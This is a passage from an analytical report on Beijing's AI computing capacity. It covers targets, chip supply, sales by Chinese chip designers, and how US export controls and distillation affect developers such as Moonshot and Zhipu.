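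The city's main stated reason for the corridor is electricity. It wants to use renewable power from the surrounding area and the west, and it requires new AI computing centres to run entirely on green power. CGTN describes energy supply as a key constraint on further growth.

Power rules inside Beijing have become stricter too. Since 2026 the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology has planned surcharges for data centres whose power usage effectiveness (PUE) is above 1.35. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. A centre with a PUE of 1.5 would pay an extra 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour on a tenth of its electricity, which averages 0.02 yuan per kilowatt-hour across all the electricity it uses. The surcharge alone is probably too small to drive a company out of the city.

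Land is probably another reason, though the corridor plan does not mention it. The city is trying to shrink its built-up area, and it removed another 6.6 square kilometres of construction land in 2024, according to the government work report in the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京工业年鉴 2025* (2025).

Moving data centres west can provide cheaper electricity but does not solve the chip shortage, because US export controls apply throughout China. An H100 needs the same licence whether it is going to Inner Mongolia or Haidian. Tencent's president said a GPU shortage was the main reason the company spent less than planned in 2025, the China Securities Journal reported.

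Chip supply can influence where developers rent computing power. If a data centre in Hebei already has suitable accelerators, a Beijing company can use them without importing any. This was probably part of the city's reasoning in 2023, when officials turned to Tianjin and Hebei because local capacity was short. Less efficient chips also use more electricity for the same work, so switching to them could make distant power sources more attractive.

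Some Beijing developers were using computing capacity outside the city well before the corridor plan. Officials in Hohhot said that half of 70 large models registered in Beijing were being trained in Inner Mongolia, China's State Council (2024) reported. In December 2023 the bureau signed a memorandum with Ulanqab, another Inner Mongolian city, which planned to supply Beijing with over 10,000 petaflops of green "general-purpose" computing power a year by 2025.

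### Targets and results

The city has exceeded its first capacity target and set much higher ones.

| Date | Target or plan (petaflops) | Reported result (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45,000 | 60,000 |
| Mid-2026 | – | 82,000 |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 | – |
| 2027 | about 200,000 | – |

The 2025 target comes from China Policy's summary of the bureau's 2024–2027 computing plan. The Beijing Municipal Government reported a result a third above that target in *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The city added 38,000 petaflops in 2025, so it must have started the year with about 22,000.

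The bureau reported a further 22,000 petaflops for the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026). It hopes to add another 50,000 in the second half, more than it added in all of 2025. *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026) gives the goal as a total of over 130,000 by the end of the year. The city would then need nearly 70,000 more in 2027 to reach the 200,000 that officials announced in January 2026.

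The figures for 2025 and 2026 appear to belong to one series, because 60,000 plus 22,000 equals 82,000. The city describes the 38,000 petaflops added in 2025 and the 22,000 added in early 2026 as intelligent computing, but it calls the 60,000 and the 82,000 only total capacity, which could also include ordinary servers and supercomputers. This uncertainty mainly concerns the roughly 22,000 petaflops that the city had before 2025.

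It is harder to tell whether the totals include capacity outside Beijing. They cannot include everything in the neighbouring provinces, because Hebei alone had 556,000 petaflops of intelligent computing, almost seven times Beijing's total, according to Yicai Global's *Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei to Co-Build Space Computing Power Industry Ecosystem* (2026). Hohhot had over 125,000 petaflops of all types (廉, 2026). But the city may count some outside centres that its companies own or rent.

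Officials announced the 2027 target of 200,000 petaflops together with plans for clusters in Hebei and Tianjin, but did not say whether those clusters would count toward it. If they do, the city could cover the remaining 70,000 petaflops by counting about an eighth of Hebei's existing capacity.

Beijing's 82,000 petaflops (82 exaflops) were less than 4% of the national total of 2,185 exaflops that Yicai Global gives for June 2026. This small share helps explain why the city's developers rent so much computing power elsewhere. The comparison is only rough, because officials may have started counting the national total at a lower numerical precision. That total was about 20 times the 105 exaflops implied by the central government's target for 2025, though much of the difference must be new construction.

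### What could 82,000 petaflops consist of?

Beijing does not state the numerical precision used for its computing totals. Shenzhen measures intelligent computing at 16 bits in its *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*. If Beijing does the same, and if its 82,000 petaflops are all intelligent computing, the total can be converted into numbers of chips.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 0.99 petaflops for 16-bit calculations, without the shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Huawei rates its Ascend 910C at about 0.8. The calculations are:

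- 82,000 ÷ 0.99 = about 83,000 H100s
- 82,000 ÷ 0.8 = about 102,500 Ascend 910Cs

Any mixture between these extremes would give the same total. Nvidia's H20 delivers only about 0.15 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the city would need roughly 550,000 of them to reach that total. If officials measured at 8-bit precision instead, about 41,000 H100s would be enough.

These ratings are also maximum speeds. During training, chips spend time waiting for memory and for results from other chips, so even well-run jobs often achieve less than half of the rated speed. At 40% of the rated speed, the city's 82,000 petaflops would deliver about 33,000.

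No single developer could use that much, because different companies own the chips and keep them at different sites. The Haidian platform had just over 10,000 petaflops at its last reported expansion, about an eighth of the mid-2026 total. A developer that needs one large cluster has to keep its model small enough to train at a site of that size, or deal with the difficulty of training across several sites.

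## Do Beijing's AI companies depend less on US chips?

Beijing's AI companies can use Chinese chips for more of their work than they could in 2022. But two of the city's leading developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, still appear to need Nvidia chips to train their largest models. In November 2026 both faced possible delays, which people familiar with their plans linked partly to the new US rule on overseas data centres. Sales by the city's chip designers have grown quickly, but it is unclear how many of their chips go to users in Beijing.

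### Sales by the city's chip designers

Cambricon's revenue more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to 9.53 billion yuan, and its net profit reached 3.71 billion yuan. These unaudited figures come from the company's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (寒武纪, 2026). Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* attributes the growth to the AI boom and strong Chinese demand for homegrown chips.

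Moore Threads grew faster from a smaller base. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.55 billion yuan, nearly 19 times the figure a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026). This implies revenue of only about 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, so the increase is partly due to a very weak quarter a year earlier. The company also made a small profit, ahead of its goal of becoming profitable in 2027.

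The table compares the two companies with MetaX, a Shanghai competitor that has published a forecast range.

| Company | Base | Revenue, January–September 2026 (billion yuan) | Growth on 2025 | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Beijing | 9.53 | 107% | 3.71 |
| Moore Threads | Beijing | 3.29 | 319% | 0.04 |
| MetaX | Shanghai | 2.54–3.11 | 106–151% | 0.59–0.72 |

Revenue is an imperfect measure of Beijing's chip supply because it does not show how many chips a company made or how fast they are, and because Cambricon and Moore Threads sell to customers across China.

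Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip business, is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a target valuation of $50 billion. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars, cites a report in The Information that Reuters could not immediately verify. According to that report, Kunlunxin asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned share purchase. Orders placed to get shares are weak evidence that customers prefer the chips to Nvidia's. Tencent was already a customer and ByteDance was considering the chips, according to RYT9's *Baidu เล็งส่ง Kunlunxin* (2026), a Thai summary of the same report.

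### Stockpiles and limits on production

Cambricon and Moore Threads are both spending heavily on inventory. At the end of September, Cambricon held inventory worth 11.67 billion yuan, up 136% since the end of 2025. 郑 (2026) reported in *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* that Moore Threads held 3.36 billion yuan, up 152%. Each company's inventory was worth more than its revenue for the previous nine months.

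Companies value inventory at cost, so the stockpiles are larger than this comparison suggests. Moore Threads made a gross profit of 1.77 billion yuan on revenue of 3.29 billion, so the goods it sold cost about 1.52 billion. At that pace, its inventory would last roughly 20 months, or less if sales keep rising.

The China Securities Journal, in an article republished by 凤凰网 as *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), interprets Cambricon's inventory and its payments to suppliers as an effort to secure production capacity. This is plausible for a company on the Entity List, whose suppliers could face new restrictions. But customers' advance payments to Cambricon fell from 188 million yuan in June to 141 million in September, so the company may also be building stock before it has firm orders. The totals don't show how much of the inventory is finished chips and how much is memory or partly finished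 goods.

Cambricon will have to produce much more to meet its revenue target. It aims for a total of at least 100 billion yuan from 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). After bringing in 9.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, it would have to average about 10 billion yuan in each of the remaining nine quarters, nearly three times its record third quarter.

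Chip manufacturing capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory both limit how fast Chinese chip designers can grow. An accelerator needs a working processor and several stacks of this memory, so whichever runs out first limits how many a company can finish. If a foundry delivers 500,000 working processors that each need eight stacks, but the designer can get only 2 million stacks, it can finish only 250,000 accelerators until it gets more memory.

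In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei is based in Shenzhen but supplies data centres across China. If all 200,000 chips were Ascend 910Cs, they would supply about 160,000 petaflops at 16 bits, roughly twice the total that Beijing reported for mid-2026. The estimate is old for such a fast-growing industry, and Kessler had an interest in presenting the controls as effective. It also does not cover Cambricon or Moore Threads.

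The city's subsidy for chip buyers cannot remove either production limit. If manufacturers are already making as many chips as they can, the subsidy may help a Beijing company outbid one in Shanghai, or it may just raise the price. It could increase output over several years if it makes chip designers and manufacturers confident enough in future sales to invest.

### What do developers use Chinese chips for?

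The bureau's capacity totals count Chinese and foreign chips together, so they do not show what share of Beijing's computing power comes from Chinese chips. Other evidence comes from individual companies and models.

Chinese chips are easier to adopt for inference than for training, because a company can serve users from many small groups of chips. Moore Threads says its chips supported new open models, including Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, from the day they were released, according to 凤凰网's *国产GPU巨头宣布：扭亏，营收暴增超1700%* (2026). This shows that customers can run these models on Chinese hardware, but not which chips Zhipu and Moonshot use for their own services or used for training.

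In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's FlagOS project also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about a thousand chips from Hygon, another Chinese company.

GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship language model, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about 94 times as many as the model trained on Hygon chips. A person familiar with the matter said that new US limits on overseas computing could delay GLM-5.5's launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The limits could cause such a delay only if Zhipu planned to use restricted chips abroad, so it had probably not moved all its training to domestic hardware.

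Moore Threads and the cloud business of JD.com, a Beijing company, plan a cluster of 100,000 chips for training and inference. The city wants a domestic cluster of the same size, but it is unclear whether the two plans refer to one project. If the companies build the cluster and developers train leading models on it, that would be much stronger evidence than current sales figures that domestic chips are replacing US ones.

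Chinese media also reported in early 2025 that as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. That figure is national, so it is weak evidence about Beijing, and it may no longer apply. The city says that over 99% of training tasks on the Haidian cluster finish, but this measures reliability rather than use, since a cluster could complete every task and still be idle for much of the day.

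Computing capacity can sit idle in one place while developers elsewhere run short. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 when users of its Kimi K3 model strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). A developer in that position cannot quickly use spare chips if they are too slow, lack the necessary software or sit in clusters that are too small.

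### Moonshot and Nvidia's chips

Among Beijing's developers, Moonshot offers the clearest evidence of continuing dependence on US chips. Soon after it released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that the US government bars Chinese companies from buying. Moonshot did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

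Kratsios described both activities as violations, but they raise different legal questions. Importing the servers into China without a licence would be smuggling. Renting chips from a foreign owner in Thailand could have been legal at the time, depending on who owned them and how they got there. American law did not then restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

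Moonshot kept looking for Nvidia chips after the accusation. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in late July that the company wanted them for a significantly larger successor to K3. By early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking remote access to chips in Europe.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) also describes a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's restricted B300 chips. Moonshot disputes this evidence. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips. If these did, the deal covered 256 chips with about 580 petaflops of 16-bit computing power, less than 1% of Beijing's reported total. That is enough for experiments or for serving users, but small for training a leading model. One disputed contract is also too little evidence to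 tell how common smuggled chips are in Beijing.

Legal access to computing power abroad may have mattered more. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If this is right, neither the city's computing programmes nor available domestic chips could quickly replace the computing power Moonshot rents abroad.

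Moonshot may not lose all of that access, because its existing suppliers have until February 2027 to obtain licences and the rule has a size threshold. It might still rent amounts below the threshold from several unconnected data centres for inference and experiments, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training job.

### How far behind are the city's models?

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The projection covers Chinese developers in general. Ahmed attributed the possible lag to several causes, including export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on answers from a more capable one).

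Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as competitive at release as the last. If a company releases a major model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average and six months old at most. If it releases one every twelve months, those figures double.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted attention in July 2026 because it approached the performance of leading US systems even though the company had comparatively little computing power, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). DIGITIMES attributed this to months of work on the model's design and training methods, while Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Both explanations could be partly true.

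Distillation makes it harder to judge from a model's quality how much its developer depends on US chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from another company's model, which saves some of the computing power and research needed to produce good training examples itself. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, K3's performance depended partly on the US chips Anthropic used to train and run Fable, even if Moonshot used no US chips itself.

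Distillation of American models appears to be widespread. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on the same investigation, concludes that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

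American developers have since made distillation harder. One of Reuters' sources said the developers' safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late. Zhipu had planned to release it in November, before the new rule on overseas data centres could have had much effect, so the controls probably did not cause the first part of the delay.

In the meantime, Zhipu has tried to get better performance from a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, developers can make up for part of a chip shortage with better engineering, though US companies can use the same kinds of improvement on larger clusters.

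### Have the controls held developers back or helped Chinese chipmakers?

In an early assessment in 2023, Heide argued that the controls were obstructing Chinese industrial policy and considered it unclear whether policymakers could overcome the shortage. Since then, the city has reported large increases in computing power, domestic chip designers have become profitable, and Moonshot has produced a model close to the leading American ones. The controls did not stop Beijing's developers, but the delays at Moonshot and Zhipu suggest that Heide was right about the pressure on them.

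Heide also identified a shortage of high-quality data as an important constraint. Distillation can ease both the data and chip shortages, which is another reason not to attribute every delay at Zhipu to export controls.

The best evidence that the controls hold developers back is the Reuters reporting on Moonshot and Zhipu. It relies on unnamed people, but they describe specific products and release dates. The reporting does not show whether the city's policy helped. Without municipal support, Moonshot's delay might have been longer or the same.

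The growth of Cambricon and Moore Threads is some evidence for the view, which Caixin Global took in 2025, that the controls sped up the replacement of US chips with Chinese ones. The companies mostly credit demand for AI. Cambricon's founder, Chen Tianshi, said in October 2026 that demand for AI computing remained strong enough to support steady growth. Companies that sell shares have reasons to emphasise customers over government help, but demand did grow worldwide, and Chinese designers would probably have sold more chips even without the controls. Their sales don't show how much of the increase came from customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

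A third view is that both effects are real but appear at different times. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term while giving the central government more incentive to develop its own. This view fits the evidence from Beijing best, since developers lose access as soon as a rule takes effect, while chip designers need years to improve their products and secure production. For the most advanced training chips, it is still a forecast, and it concerns national policy.

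Cambricon recorded 123 million yuan of government subsidies as non-recurring income in the first nine months of 2026, equal to 1.3% of its revenue and 3.3% of its net profit. The company would have been highly profitable without these subsidies. But the figure leaves out some regular subsidies and any government support for Cambricon's customers, and it does not separate city from central funding.

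The city's spending on computing subsidies also looks small compared with the market. The more plausible official figure, just over 700 million yuan since 2023, equals about 7% of Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the subsidy money probably paid for time on Nvidia chips. Subsidies can still influence what individual companies buy, especially small ones, but they are unlikely to explain most of the growth in domestic chip sales.

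Revenue at Shanghai-based MetaX grew about as fast as at Beijing-based Cambricon, or faster, which also suggests that national demand or central policy helped both companies. The comparison cannot rule out an effect from municipal policy, because Shanghai also supports domestic chips. To measure the effect of Beijing's subsidy, an analyst would need to know which buyers received it and which chips similar buyers chose if they did not.

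Central government spending could soon make such a comparison harder. The $295 billion national data centre programme that Udinmwen described is nearly 3,000 times the roughly $100 million the city had spent on computing subsidies by January 2026. If the programme goes ahead at that scale, Beijing's chip designers could gain large orders regardless of the city's own policy.
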